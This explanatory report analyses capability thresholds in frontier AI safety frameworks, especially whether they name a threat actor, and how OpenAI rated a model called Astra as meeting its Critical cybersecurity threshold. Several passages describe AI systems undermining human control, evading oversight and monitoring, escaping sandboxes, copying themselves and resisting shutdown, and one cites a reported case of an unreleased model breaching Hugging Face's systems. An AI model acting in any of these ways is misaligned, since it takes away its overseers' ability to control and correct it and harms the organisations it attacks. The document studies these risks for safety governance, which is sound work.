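# Capability thresholds that name no threat actor in frontier AI safety frameworks

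## What is a capability threshold, and where does the threat actor come in?

A frontier safety framework is a published policy in which an AI developer explains how it will recognise that a model has become dangerous and how it will respond. "Frontier" refers to the most capable general-purpose models of the day. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), most frameworks concentrate on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, advanced cyber capabilities, and highly autonomous models. For each danger, the developer usually describes a capability threshold, which is the level of capability at which a model needs further assessment or stronger safeguards.

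Some thresholds name the kind of person the model would help, such as a beginner trying to make a known biological weapon. Others mention no attacker and refer to what the model can do alone, or to how much harm would follow. The choice affects what a developer has to test before deciding that a model has crossed the threshold.

The idea of such a policy came in 2023 from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) dates the first pilot to September of that year, and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) followed in December. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish frameworks, and four more joined them later. By December 2025 METR counted twelve published policies, and all but Naver's, Cohere's and NVIDIA's contained capability thresholds. California's Senate Bill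 53 now requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and describe the thresholds they use.

### From threat model to safeguards

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out every step from a feared harm to a set of protections, and its entry for biology and chemistry is a convenient example. Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that OpenAI is revising the framework. OpenAI was still applying the framework's thresholds in September, when its *Path to Astra* announced that a model called Astra had met one of them.

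Setting a capability threshold starts with a threat model, a step-by-step account of how a capability could lead to severe harm. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) summarises the Californian law and New York's RAISE Act as defining catastrophic risk by more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than one billion dollars in damage. An attack that killed two hundred people would therefore be a catastrophe under the statutes but fall short of OpenAI's definition, although OpenAI adds that its other safety work covers lesser harms.

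OpenAI tracks a capability most closely when the risk from it meets five criteria. The causal path to the harm must be plausible, tests must be able to measure the capability, and the harm must be both severe and either immediate or impossible to remedy. The fifth criterion is that the outcome be "net new", meaning that it could not be achieved "at that scale, by that threat actor, or for that cost" with existing tools and without frontier AI. The threat actor can therefore enter the reasoning before the threshold is worded. Almost by definition, someone can already make known biological and chemical weapons, but a model could enable more people to make them. Accordingly, the risk that OpenAI attaches to its threshold for these weapons is that terror attacks by non-state actors become more likely and more frequent.

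The developer derives the threshold from the threat model. Google DeepMind describes this step most clearly, in an account that METR reproduces. The company identifies the main paths to severe harm and then looks for the "minimal set of capabilities a model must possess" to take them. OpenAI uses two levels. High thresholds cover capabilities that significantly increase existing routes to severe harm, and Critical thresholds cover those that could open a new kind of route with no ready precedent. A model reaches the High level for biology and chemistry when it gives novices enough help to create known threats.

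Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, reviewed several developers' cyber thresholds and concluded that industry thresholds typically lack grounding in specific threat models. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) likewise observes that many frameworks do not explicitly connect capabilities with their possible effects in the world. OpenAI does list a risk beside each threshold, but its description of the risk from novices is one sentence long and does not estimate how many people would try to make a weapon or how many would succeed.

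The next step is to test, or evaluate, the model. OpenAI runs automated tests before every deployment that the framework covers, and decides in advance which scores would indicate that the model has crossed a threshold. The tests for biological weapons cover five stages of making one: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. They include questions about troubleshooting laboratory processes, and check whether the model can operate relevant tools itself, for instance to order precursor materials online. If OpenAI needs more evidence, it can commission slower work, such as expert red-teaming (specialists probing the model for dangerous help), outside assessments or laboratory studies.

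A test can easily understate what a model can do, because the model refuses to answer or the testers have set it up badly. Elicitation is the testers' effort to draw out the most a model can do. OpenAI uses the most capable settings, a variant of the model that almost never refuses on safety grounds, and the best available scaffold, meaning the software that lets a model use tools and work through a long task. If the company means to release the model's weights (the numerical parameters that make it up), the testers should also fine-tune it, as anyone who downloaded the weights could. The stated aim is to approximate what "the adversary contemplated by our threat model" could extract. OpenAI therefore sets the standard for the test by what an imagined attacker could do, even when no human takes part in it. Since scaffolds keep improving, OpenAI regards any single result as a lower bound on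 the model's capability.

These tests measure the model, but the threshold concerns what a novice can achieve with it, which can be observed directly only in a trial with human participants. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, an internal body of company leaders, receives the scores in a Capabilities Report and judges how far they support a conclusion about the threshold. The group can find that the model has or has not crossed the threshold, or ask for deeper research. The scores inform the finding but don't settle it, since under the framework the group is expected to use "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence".

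OpenAI may also act before it knows whether a model meets a threshold. In August 2026 it said that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, and it paused any work on the model that did not meet stricter security requirements. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI took the same approach in 2025, when its models began to show advanced biology capabilities. This precaution makes the public record harder to interpret, because a developer may apply the safeguards for a threshold without having shown that its model meets the threshold's wording.

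Safeguards are the last step. For a model at the High level in biology and chemistry, OpenAI requires security controls of a matching standard, and protection against misuse before it releases the model outside the company. This protection may come from a model that refuses harmful requests and withstands jailbreaks (prompts crafted to get around a refusal), from monitoring that catches malicious users before they do an unacceptable amount of harm, or from limiting access to people the company has reason to trust. The Safety Advisory Group then assesses whether the safeguards reduce the risk enough and makes a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership decides. At the Critical level, OpenAI commits to halting further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

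### The parts of a threshold sentence

Developers word their thresholds differently but draw on the same five parts: who uses the model, what the model does, against what target, compared with what baseline, and with what result. A developer can leave out any of these. For example, OpenAI's High threshold for biology and chemistry includes four of the five.

| Part | OpenAI's High threshold for biology and chemistry |
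|---|---|
| User | "Novice" actors, meaning "anyone with a basic relevant technical background" |
| What the model does | Provides "meaningful counterfactual assistance" |
| Target | Not stated |
| Baseline | "Unlimited access to baseline of tools available in 2021" |
| Result | The novices can "create known biological or chemical threats" |

The user does most of the work here. Without the novice, the sentence would describe a model that helps people to create known threats, and a specialist might get some help of that sort from a good textbook. Microsoft's framework, as METR quotes it, makes the effect visible, because it keeps the result roughly constant and changes the person. Some assistance to an expert with PhD-level education in developing a known CBRN threat puts a model at medium risk. Meaningful uplift to a medium-skilled actor, for example someone with a STEM education, puts it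 at high risk, and a significant lowering of the barriers for a low-skilled actor makes the risk critical. (The amount of help rises along with the risk level, so the person is not the only thing that changes.)

OpenAI's earlier risk ratings also depended on whether a model could help experts or novices. METR records that the company rated o1-preview and o1-mini "medium" risk, a level it has since abolished, because they could help experts with the operational planning of known biological threats. OpenAI was concerned that its later deep research system, before mitigations, was "on the cusp of being able to meaningfully help novices".

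Developers differ on who counts as a novice. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company has since replaced, referred to people with basic technical backgrounds and gave an undergraduate STEM degree as its example. The framework of G42, an AI company based in Abu Dhabi, refers to an individual with only introductory biology experience. A model could plausibly give enough help to the STEM graduate but not to the beginner, in which case it would cross Anthropic's threshold but not G42's.

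The phrase "counterfactual assistance" implies a baseline. Uplift is how much better someone does at a task with the model than with the tools they would otherwise have, so it can't be measured until the developer specifies those tools. OpenAI uses a fixed baseline of unlimited access to the tools of 2021, the year before ChatGPT appeared. Amazon's cyber threshold, which Jackson and colleagues reproduce, requires material uplift beyond other publicly available research or tools, so its baseline rises as public tools improve. If each new model were only slightly better than what the public already had, none might provide much uplift by Amazon's measure, even after the series as a whole had made novices far more capable than they were in 2021.

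A fixed baseline does not settle what to do when a competitor has already released an equally capable model. OpenAI addresses this in its rules for safeguards, not in the threshold. If it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released such a model without comparable protections, OpenAI may adjust its own protections, provided that it publicly discloses the adjustment, does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and remains more protective than the other developer.

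OpenAI does not say how many more novices would have to succeed, or how much sooner, for assistance to count as "meaningful". Such gaps are fairly common. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) notes that five leading developers had published or updated fuller frameworks, but that these still sometimes lacked quantitative thresholds.

Small differences in the result also matter. OpenAI's threshold concerns whether novices can create a weapon. Anthropic's version 2.2 concerned whether they could create or obtain one and also deploy it, which involves more steps at which they could fail. OpenAI's threshold specifies no target, but the target matters in cybersecurity, where the difficulty of an attack depends heavily on how well the system is defended.

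### Thresholds with and without a threat actor

OpenAI says its capability thresholds describe things that an AI system might "help someone do" or might be able to "do on its own". A threat actor is a person, group or state that would use a model to cause harm. An actor-indexed threshold names the threat actor the model would help, such as the novice in OpenAI's High threshold for biology and chemistry. An actor-free threshold names no threat actor. OpenAI's Critical threshold for the same category includes one of each type. A model reaches it either by enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or by completing the whole engineering or synthesis of a biological threat without human intervention once it has the right tools.

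A threshold that concerns a model helping someone, rather than acting alone, does not always name who is helped. In version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, the CBRN threshold specifies uplift to "low to medium resourced actors", while the cyber threshold also concerns uplift but does not say to whom. A threshold can also mention a person who is not a threat actor. OpenAI compares a model's contribution to AI research with that of a mid-career research engineer, who serves only as a point of comparison.

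A threshold that names no threat actor can also rest on a threat model that includes attackers. OpenAI's High threshold for cybersecurity covers, among other things, automated operations against "reasonably hardened targets" and names no attacker. But the risk OpenAI lists beside it is that malicious cyber activity will grow once the bottlenecks that now limit it are gone, and for the Critical level OpenAI describes catastrophe caused by "unilateral actors". METR also describes the usual cyber threat model as one in which malicious actors use AI to automate or enhance their attacks. A developer that leaves the attacker out of the threshold does not need to show how much a particular kind of person gains from the model, so the model's own performance in a test can count as direct evidence that it has crossed the threshold.

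For automated AI research, the threat model itself may not require an attacker. OpenAI is concerned that new capabilities and risks could emerge faster than its oversight practices can identify them, which could happen even if everyone at the company meant well.

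## Which thresholds name no threat actor, and what do they name instead?

The main safety frameworks of OpenAI and Google DeepMind name no threat actor in their thresholds for cyberattacks or AI research, but they usually name one in their thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. A second OpenAI document, written to meet legal requirements, repeats most of the company's High threshold for cybersecurity but adds the kind of organisation that the model would help.

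### The wording in force

OpenAI's thresholds date from April 2025. OpenAI plans to revise them to "better reflect the capabilities of future models" and the environments in which they operate, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) linked the revision to models that were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds. OpenAI was still using the same levels on 5 November, when it gave a Critical rating to a model built to find and exploit security flaws, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. The April 2025 wording therefore still seems to be in force.

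The second document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026), sorts models into risk tiers and explains how the company meets Californian and European rules. Most of the upper tiers for weapons and cyberattacks repeat the High and Critical thresholds almost word for word.

The current version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* is 3.1 (April 2026). Its main thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels, mark the point at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Version 3.1 added a lower threshold, the Tracked Capability Level, for significant but not severe harm.

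Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since July 2026, combines recommendations for the whole industry with a safety roadmap and a series of Risk Reports. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, covers changes to two thresholds, one for automating AI research and development and one for developing novel biological and chemical weapons. Neither concerns cyberattacks. Their titles refer to a kind of work and a kind of weapon, but their full wording may still include an attacker, as Anthropic's weapons threshold did in version 2.2. The first threat model in the Risk Report is misalignment in high-stakes settings, where the danger comes mainly from a model that acts against its developer's intentions.

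The table below summarizes the thresholds of OpenAI and Google. A hardened target is a computer system protected by competent, current security measures. A zero-day exploit is a working attack on a flaw that the software's maker does not know about or has not fixed. Expected harm is the average harm across all possible outcomes, weighted by their probability.

| Framework | Threshold | What a model must do | What the wording names |
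|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Biology and chemistry, High | Help "novice" actors enough that they can create known threats | An actor: novices |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Biology and chemistry, Critical | Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or complete the work "without human intervention" | An actor (an expert), or an act |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Cybersecurity, High | Remove "existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", for example by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets" | An act, and a quantity (the scale of attacks) |
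| OpenAI, April 2025 | Cybersecurity, Critical | Develop zero-day exploits in "many hardened real-world critical systems", or carry out novel attacks given only a goal | An act |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | AI self-improvement, High | Have the effect of giving every OpenAI researcher a capable "mid-career research engineer assistant" | Human work |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | AI self-improvement, Critical | Be a "superhuman research-scientist agent", or produce a new generation of model in a fifth of the time needed in 2024 | Human work, or a quantity (speed) |
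| Google, April 2026 | CBRN uplift level 1 | Give "low to medium resourced actors" uplift that adds expected harm at severe scale | An actor, and a quantity (expected harm) |
| Google, April 2026 | Cyber uplift level 1 | Give enough uplift with high-impact attacks "for additional expected harm at severe scale" | A quantity (expected harm) |
| Google, April 2026 | Harmful manipulation level 1 (exploratory) | Change beliefs and behaviour enough to add expected harm at severe scale | A quantity (expected harm) |
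| Google, April 2026 | Stealth and situational awareness (Tracked) | Be able enough that Google "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control" | An act |
| Google, April 2026 | Machine learning research, acceleration level 1 | Have been used to make AI progress much faster than its historical rate | A quantity (speed) |
| Google, April 2026 | Machine learning research, automation level 1 | "Fully automate the work of any team of researchers at Google" that improves AI, at a similar cost | Human work |

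Google also has a Tracked level for CBRN weapons. It names the same low- to medium-resourced actors but requires only a material risk of attacks that cause significant harm.

### An act, a quantity or a job

The OpenAI and Google thresholds that name no threat actor instead describe an act that the model performs by itself, a change in a quantity such as speed or expected harm, or human work that the model could take over. Some combine two of these.

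OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity describes two acts, either of which is enough to meet it. A model must be able to find flaws of every severity level in many hardened systems and build working exploits for them, or to devise and carry out a new way of attacking hardened targets when given only a goal. The High threshold also describes acts, but they count because they remove bottlenecks to scaling, so it is partly a threshold about quantity.

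OpenAI's cyber thresholds name no user, so OpenAI distinguishes High from Critical by the target and the act. Targets go from "reasonably hardened" to "hardened", and vulnerabilities go from operationally relevant ones to zero-days of all severity levels. In biology, OpenAI also changes the user, from a novice at High to an expert at Critical. Microsoft's framework reverses this order and treats help to an expert as the lower risk. The two companies do not necessarily disagree about experts, since Microsoft keeps the weapon constant while OpenAI moves from known threats to novel ones.

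Google's threshold for stealth and situational awareness also describes an act, undermining human control. Google would infer this danger from a model's ability to discover and use relevant details of the setting it runs in and to get around basic oversight. But a model reaches the threshold as soon as Google *cannot rule out* the danger, so the result depends partly on how good Google's evidence is. Two equally capable models could get different results if Google had studied one more thoroughly.

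OpenAI addresses similar capabilities without setting a threshold. It lists autonomous replication and adaptation as one of its Research Categories, which are areas it studies but does not yet test for at every release. The term means a model's ability to survive, copy itself, resist shutdown and acquire resources. Most actor-free wording doesn't mention who or what starts the process, but OpenAI's definition applies "whether when explicitly instructed, or at its own initiative".

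Google relies on quantities more than OpenAI does. Three of its thresholds refer to additional expected harm, measured against a world without generative AI, according to a footnote. Of these, only the CBRN threshold also specifies whose attacks would add the harm. Google's acceleration threshold for research is about speed, and it is the only threshold in the table about the past. A model meets it if the model *has been used* to speed up AI development and progress has accelerated substantially. As worded, the threshold excludes a model that could have this effect but that nobody has yet used for the purpose.

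OpenAI gives two indicators for its Critical research threshold and treats them as signs of the same development. The leading indicator, a superhuman research agent, is defined by comparison with human work and would appear before progress sped up. The lagging indicator is a quantity, the speed of progress, which would have to stay higher for several months before a model met the threshold by that route.

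None of these thresholds depends on attacks becoming cheaper. OpenAI's High cyber threshold comes closest, since removing a bottleneck would normally make attacks cheaper, but OpenAI doesn't mention price. Only Google's automation threshold explicitly mentions cost, requiring a model to do a research team's work for roughly what the team costs.

The thresholds based on human work set very different standards. OpenAI's High level describes a model that is equivalent to giving each of its researchers an assistant, without replacing any of them. Google's automation level requires a model that can do all the work of any of the company's AI research teams. OpenAI's governance framework also uses comparisons with human work for loss of control, the risk that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Its second tier describes a model whose impact is broadly equivalent to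 that of an expert doing complex, sustained tasks, and its third describes one superior to the most expert humans on most complex projects. Both tiers also require that the model be able to evade monitoring. OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory, except for the risks related to self-improvement.

### The people who remain in the text

Thresholds that name no threat actor still mention people, but in other roles. The research thresholds use people as a standard of comparison. OpenAI measures a model against the company's own researchers as they worked in 2024, and Google measures one against its own teams. Google's manipulation threshold mentions the likely victims, whose beliefs and behaviour change, but not the manipulator.

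The word "uplift" also implies a person, because somebody has to receive it. Google's cyber threshold doesn't specify who, but the company's general definition of misuse is the risk of threat actors using the critical capabilities of a deployed or stolen model. Google mentions attackers again when it explains how well to protect a model's weights. It says that models that greatly assist cyberattacks might interest well-resourced state actors, and that for fully automated research it is concerned about superhuman systems "wielded by threat actors".

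OpenAI's table is similar. Beside the Critical cyber threshold, it lists the risk that "unilateral actors" hack military or industrial systems, or OpenAI's own infrastructure. OpenAI doesn't define the term, which could cover a lone hacker or a government acting without its allies. Beside the High threshold, the table lists the growth of malicious activity and the risk that a model able to act independently for long periods bypasses the sandboxes and monitoring that constrain it, which would compromise OpenAI's ability to track every other risk. Wording that named a human attacker would have excluded this second risk, because the intruder is the model itself.

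The Critical cyber threshold says "without human intervention", but it still allows someone to supply the tools and the goal. When OpenAI announced in September that Astra met the threshold, it explained that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws "with the right tools and access" and "without a person guiding each step". The last phrase is looser than the threshold's wording, because a person who checked in occasionally and suggested a new approach would be intervening without guiding each step.

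### An expert, or nobody

A model meets OpenAI's Critical threshold for biology and chemistry if it can either help an expert develop a novel threat or do the work alone. OpenAI compares the expert's novel threat to a new agent as serious as those in Class A, the US Centers for Disease Control category for agents with high mortality and easy transmission.

The alternatives differ in the kind of threat they require, as well as in whether a person is involved. The first requires the expert to end up with something novel and extremely dangerous. An autonomous model can meet the second by producing either a novel threat *or a regulated one*, which includes agents that are already known, and OpenAI sets no minimum severity for a regulated agent beyond its being regulated. If a model gave an expert one missing idea and the expert did all the laboratory work, the model could satisfy the first alternative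 but not the second. A model that ran an automated laboratory and made a known, regulated agent would satisfy the second, even if it had nothing to teach an expert.

Under OpenAI's thresholds, a model reaches High if it can help a novice make a known threat. It reaches Critical if it can either help an expert make a novel threat or make a regulated threat without anyone's help. Without that last criterion, which names no actor, a model that carried out the entire process of making a known weapon for an unskilled user would reach only High.

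OpenAI's description of the risk fits one of the two alternatives better than the other. It covers the spread of the ability to create a *novel* threat of Class A severity, which could cause millions of deaths, but does not explain why the autonomous production of a known agent belongs at the same level. One plausible reason is scale, because a model that needs no human labour could repeat the work wherever suitable equipment exists. But this is an inference, and a model that depends on laboratory equipment would still face physical limits that a model attacking computers would not.

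The governance framework repeats this either/or threshold unchanged in its third tier for CBRN weapons and the novice threshold in its second. OpenAI changed who the user is only in the second tier for cyberattacks.

### "Small organizations" in OpenAI's second document

Under the Preparedness Framework, a model is High in cybersecurity if it removes bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations. A model meets Tier 2 of the governance framework if it provides "substantial capability uplift to small organizations" by removing those bottlenecks. Both texts give the same two examples: automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, and automating the discovery and exploitation of operationally relevant vulnerabilities. Tier 2 specifies the user and leaves the other four parts of the threshold sentence nearly unchanged.

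Taken literally, Tier 2 is narrower than the High threshold. Any model that meets Tier 2 must also meet High, because it can only help small organisations by removing the same bottlenecks. But at least three kinds of model could meet High without reaching Tier 2.

- *A model that is too expensive for a small group.* It might break into reasonably hardened networks from start to finish, but need computing power that only a government or a large company could afford. The model automates whole attacks, yet a small organisation gains little from it.
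- *A model that relieves a shortage only large attackers have.* An intelligence agency might hold more stolen access than its staff can exploit, in which case automation would greatly increase what it could do. A gang of five with two victims a month has no such backlog.
- *A model that attacks without being asked.* Axios reports that an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The breach helped no small organisation. It is direct evidence of what a model can do, but it bears on Tier 2 only if one argues that a small group could have directed the same ability.

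OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models also show how the two wordings could diverge. Their system card, a report on the models' tests and safeguards, treats all three as High in cybersecurity. In testing, two of them, Sol and Terra, found vulnerabilities and pieces of exploits but could not carry out autonomous, end-to-end attacks against hardened targets. This is consistent with the High threshold, which requires only "reasonably hardened" targets and can also be met by automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities. The rating may also reflect precaution, since OpenAI had already said in *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* that it was planning and evaluating as though each new model could reach High.

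Whether these models reach Tier 2 depends on who would turn their partial results into a complete attack. A group that employs an exploit developer could do this and save a good deal of time, but a small group without one might be left with a list of flaws it can't use. Sol and Terra fell short of complete attacks, but that finding doesn't show how often small organisations have an exploit developer, so a tester would need evidence about the organisations as well as the model.

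In practice, the gap between Tier 2 and High may be smaller than the wording implies. OpenAI's examples for Tier 2 include scaling up existing attacks, finding vulnerabilities in technically novel ways, and running stealthy campaigns. All of them describe the model's own performance rather than a small organisation becoming more capable. If OpenAI accepts such demonstrations as proof of uplift, a model could reach Tier 2 on much the same evidence as High. OpenAI also doesn't define "small" or "substantial" or state a baseline for the uplift, although its CBRN tier keeps the baseline of tools available in 2021.

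A small organisation is not necessarily a threat actor. A security firm with ten employees would gain from the same automation as a criminal group of that size. OpenAI presumably has attackers in mind, since the tier belongs to a category called cyber offence, but the wording describes the user's size, not their intentions.

OpenAI's general definition of cyber risk in the same document is broader than Tier 2. It covers both lower barriers to entry for malicious actors and greater impact from offensive operations, whereas the uplift to small organisations in Tier 2 concerns only barriers. A model that made already powerful attackers far more destructive but offered little to anyone else would pose a cyber risk under OpenAI's definition but would not fit Tier 2. It might reach Tier 3 only if it could work without human intervention or devise novel attacks when given only a goal.

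The governance framework does not explain the addition, so any explanation is a guess. One is that the framework has a separate category for loss of control, so its cyber tiers can focus on misuse, whereas the Preparedness Framework puts malicious users and escaping models in the same row. Another is that OpenAI drew on the phrase about barriers to entry in its own definition of the risk.

The difference has some legal significance because OpenAI designates the governance framework as its framework under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (Senate Bill 53). When OpenAI (2026) announced the governance framework, it said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" for managing the most serious risks, including through practices that go beyond the law. OpenAI could therefore rate a model High under the Preparedness Framework and require the matching safeguards, while the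 same model fell below Tier 2 under the governance framework.

### Why biology names people more often

Neither OpenAI nor Google explains beside its thresholds why it leaves out an attacker, but their descriptions of the risks suggest reasons. OpenAI defines its biological and chemical category as the ability to "accelerate and expand access to" research, development and skill-building, including expert knowledge and help with laboratory work. The danger is that more people will be able to do what few can do now, which is hard to describe without saying who those people are. In cybersecurity, by contrast, OpenAI emphasises the automation and volume of attacks, and its concern about AI research does not depend on an attacker.

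Google comes closest to justifying the choice of actor in its CBRN threshold. It says that low to medium resourced actors are likely to experience the most uplift, but it says this to explain why the model's weights don't need even stronger protection. Google describes the research capability as a risk factor for severe harm through misuse, misalignment, or what it calls structural risks, and a threshold that named a threat actor would cover only misuse.

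The remaining reasons are inferences. A biological weapon requires physical work, and as long as people do most of it, their skill affects whether they succeed. A cyberattack can take place entirely in software, where a model can do every step and a tester can observe each one. The range of plausible cyberattackers is also wider, from teenagers to intelligence services, so naming one group would leave others out. Research automation is different because the user is normally the developer.

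Ease of testing probably matters too. OpenAI tracks only capabilities that it can measure, and cyber tests produce scores without human participants. OpenAI reports that scores on capture-the-flag challenges, which involve breaking into a deliberately vulnerable system to retrieve hidden text, rose from 27% for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that November. These scores don't indicate who would use the model, so they are easier to compare with a threshold that names no threat actor. This isn't enough to conclude that OpenAI worded the threshold to suit the test.

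A threshold's subject does not fully determine whether it names a threat actor. OpenAI's Research Category for nuclear and radiological weapons names none, though it concerns the same broad class of danger as biology. OpenAI says it can't fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting, so it may not know enough to single out an actor. Tier 2, by contrast, is a cyber threshold that does name one.

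How much work the model leaves for people explains more of the pattern. OpenAI generally says whom a model assists, but when the model does everything, it mentions no user in either biology or cybersecurity, because the user's skill no longer affects the result. Google's thresholds for cyberattacks and manipulation don't fit this explanation, since they name no user even though a person may still do much of the work. For cyberattacks, Google's remark about well-resourced state actors suggests that it did not want to limit the threshold to the weaker attackers it names for CBRN weapons.

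## How is it decided that a model can exploit hardened targets on its own?

A model can meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity either by building zero-day exploits for many hardened systems or by carrying out a novel attack when given only a high-level goal. In September 2026, OpenAI decided for the first time that a model had met the threshold, using test results and expert judgement. Judgement was necessary because tests can establish whether a model meets some parts of the threshold's wording but not others.

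### What each phrase requires

A language model produces text, so it can attack a computer only through software that turns its output into actions. The threshold covers "tool-augmented" models but does not specify the tools. This matters little when a model succeeds, since the tester can list the tools it had. But a model that fails might have succeeded with a better debugger or scaffold, and because scaffolds keep improving, the same model could succeed if tested again a year later.

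Whether an exploit is "functional" is easiest to check, because the tester can run it and see whether it gives the access it should. Confirming that it is a zero-day takes longer, because someone has to find out whether the software's makers already knew of the flaw. The exploit route requires the model to build the exploit, but not to use it against anyone.

Security researchers grade flaws by severity, from nuisances to flaws that give an attacker complete control of a machine. By "all severity levels", OpenAI probably means that the model can exploit even the most serious flaws. Read literally, the phrase also requires it to exploit minor ones, but it would be odd to rate a model lower because it had found only serious flaws. OpenAI could settle this by choosing a grading scale and reporting test results at each level, but the framework doesn't name a scale.

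No test can settle what counts as "many". Ten exploits for one browser would be many exploits but would target only one system. OpenAI also doesn't say whether it means an absolute number or a share of the systems the model attempts. If a model broke into twenty systems out of a thousand, that would count as many on the first reading but probably not on the second.

The systems must also be hardened, real and critical. A tester can list a system's protections, but someone still has to judge whether they make it "hardened" or only "reasonably hardened", which is all the High threshold requires. "Real-world" is clearer and excludes simulated networks. "Critical" could refer to infrastructure, such as the controls of a power station, or to any software that many people depend on. The framework's description of the risk mentions military and industrial systems, which favours the narrower meaning.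 When OpenAI explained the threshold in *Path to Astra*, however, it referred to "many well-protected systems" and left out "critical".

Test logs show whether a person intervened, but evaluators still have to decide which interventions count as help. Suggesting where to look for a flaw clearly counts. Telling the model that its exploit failed is harder to classify, because the model might have discovered this on its own.

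The attack route is in some ways easier to meet. It doesn't mention severity or use the words "many", "real-world" or "critical", so success against a few hardened targets in a simulation might be enough. But the model must carry out the whole attack using a novel strategy. Experts judge whether the strategy is novel, and they can compare it only with attacks they know about. OpenAI's description of the risk includes novel zero-days among novel operations, so the two routes overlap.

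| Phrase | What a test can settle | What needs judgement |
|---|---|---|
| "Tool-augmented" | Which tools the model had | Whether better tools would have changed a failure |
| "Functional zero-day exploits" | Whether the exploit works | Little, once the makers confirm that the flaw was unknown |
| "All severity levels" | The severity of each flaw, on a given scale | Which scale to use, and whether minor flaws matter |
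| "Many" | How many systems the model exploited | How many are enough |
| "Hardened real-world critical systems" | Which protections were active, and whether the system is real | Whether it is hardened and critical enough |
| "Without human intervention" | What people did during the test | Which of their actions count |
| "Novel strategies" from a "high level desired goal" | Whether the attack succeeded, and what instructions the model had | Whether the strategy is new and the goal general enough |

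### The wording of December 2023

In the first version of OpenAI's framework, the exploit route covered "all software projects". No finite number of tests could show that a model can exploit all of them. The 2025 version replaced this with the much narrower "many hardened real-world critical systems", which a model could plausibly exploit and a tester could plausibly investigate. OpenAI kept the wording of the attack route.

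In 2023, a model was High if it could find and develop proofs of concept for high-value exploits against hardened targets without human intervention. (A proof of concept shows that an exploit works but may not be ready for use.) OpenAI's 2025 revision also lowered the standard for High to "reasonably hardened" targets and reserved autonomous exploits of hardened systems for Critical. A model that built a working exploit for one hardened browser would have fitted the 2023 description of High almost exactly, but under the 2025 wording it would be part of the way to Critical.

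This makes the first Critical rating harder to compare with what OpenAI had in mind in 2023. The rating reflects both a large improvement in models and a threshold that no longer refers to all software. OpenAI changed the wording more than a year before it rated Astra, so there is no reason to think it did so for that model. The revision was also incomplete, because OpenAI still describes the danger of exploits "for all software" beside the 2025 threshold.

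The 2023 version better explains why the threshold names no attacker. OpenAI wrote that high-value exploits are scarce and easy to use, and that the ability to produce them would be "usable by actors of many skill levels". If a model delivers a finished exploit, its user doesn't need the skill to develop one. The Medium level, by contrast, covered models that made human operators more productive, for example by more than doubling their speed on important tasks.

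OpenAI announced that a model had met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity in the second version of its Preparedness Framework less than seventeen months after publishing the wording. Some readers had thought OpenAI's Critical thresholds were too high. The blogger thezvi said so of the 2023 version in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, and *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the second version, said the new cybersecurity threshold sounded "extremely high".

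### From "cannot rule out" to Critical

OpenAI first said that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, then unreleased, on 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It based this on expert assessments and the results of evaluations from the previous few days, but it described the evaluations as preliminary and gave no scores. On 18 August, it still said only that Astra "may meet" the threshold. On 1 September, after more tests, it said that it believed Astra did meet the threshold, and two days later it published further evidence in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

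The August and September statements require different evidence. OpenAI can fail to rule out a capability simply because its tests have become too easy, but it needs positive evidence to say that a model has the capability. OpenAI notes in its governance framework that some evaluations can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but that passing them doesn't establish that it has. The benchmark results removed grounds for thinking that Astra was below Critical, but the case that it had reached Critical depended more on what it did to real, well-protected software.

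OpenAI doesn't state which route Astra satisfied. Its summary in *Path to Astra* follows the exploit route, as does most of the evidence.

#### The automated tests

The first result OpenAI presented was Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs web page code in Google's Chrome browser. The model receives a description of each flaw and its fix, and has to build an exploit. It makes five attempts at each flaw and earns partial credit for intermediate steps, or full credit if any attempt runs code of the model's choice. Astra achieved a perfect score even at the lowest level of reasoning effort OpenAI tested.

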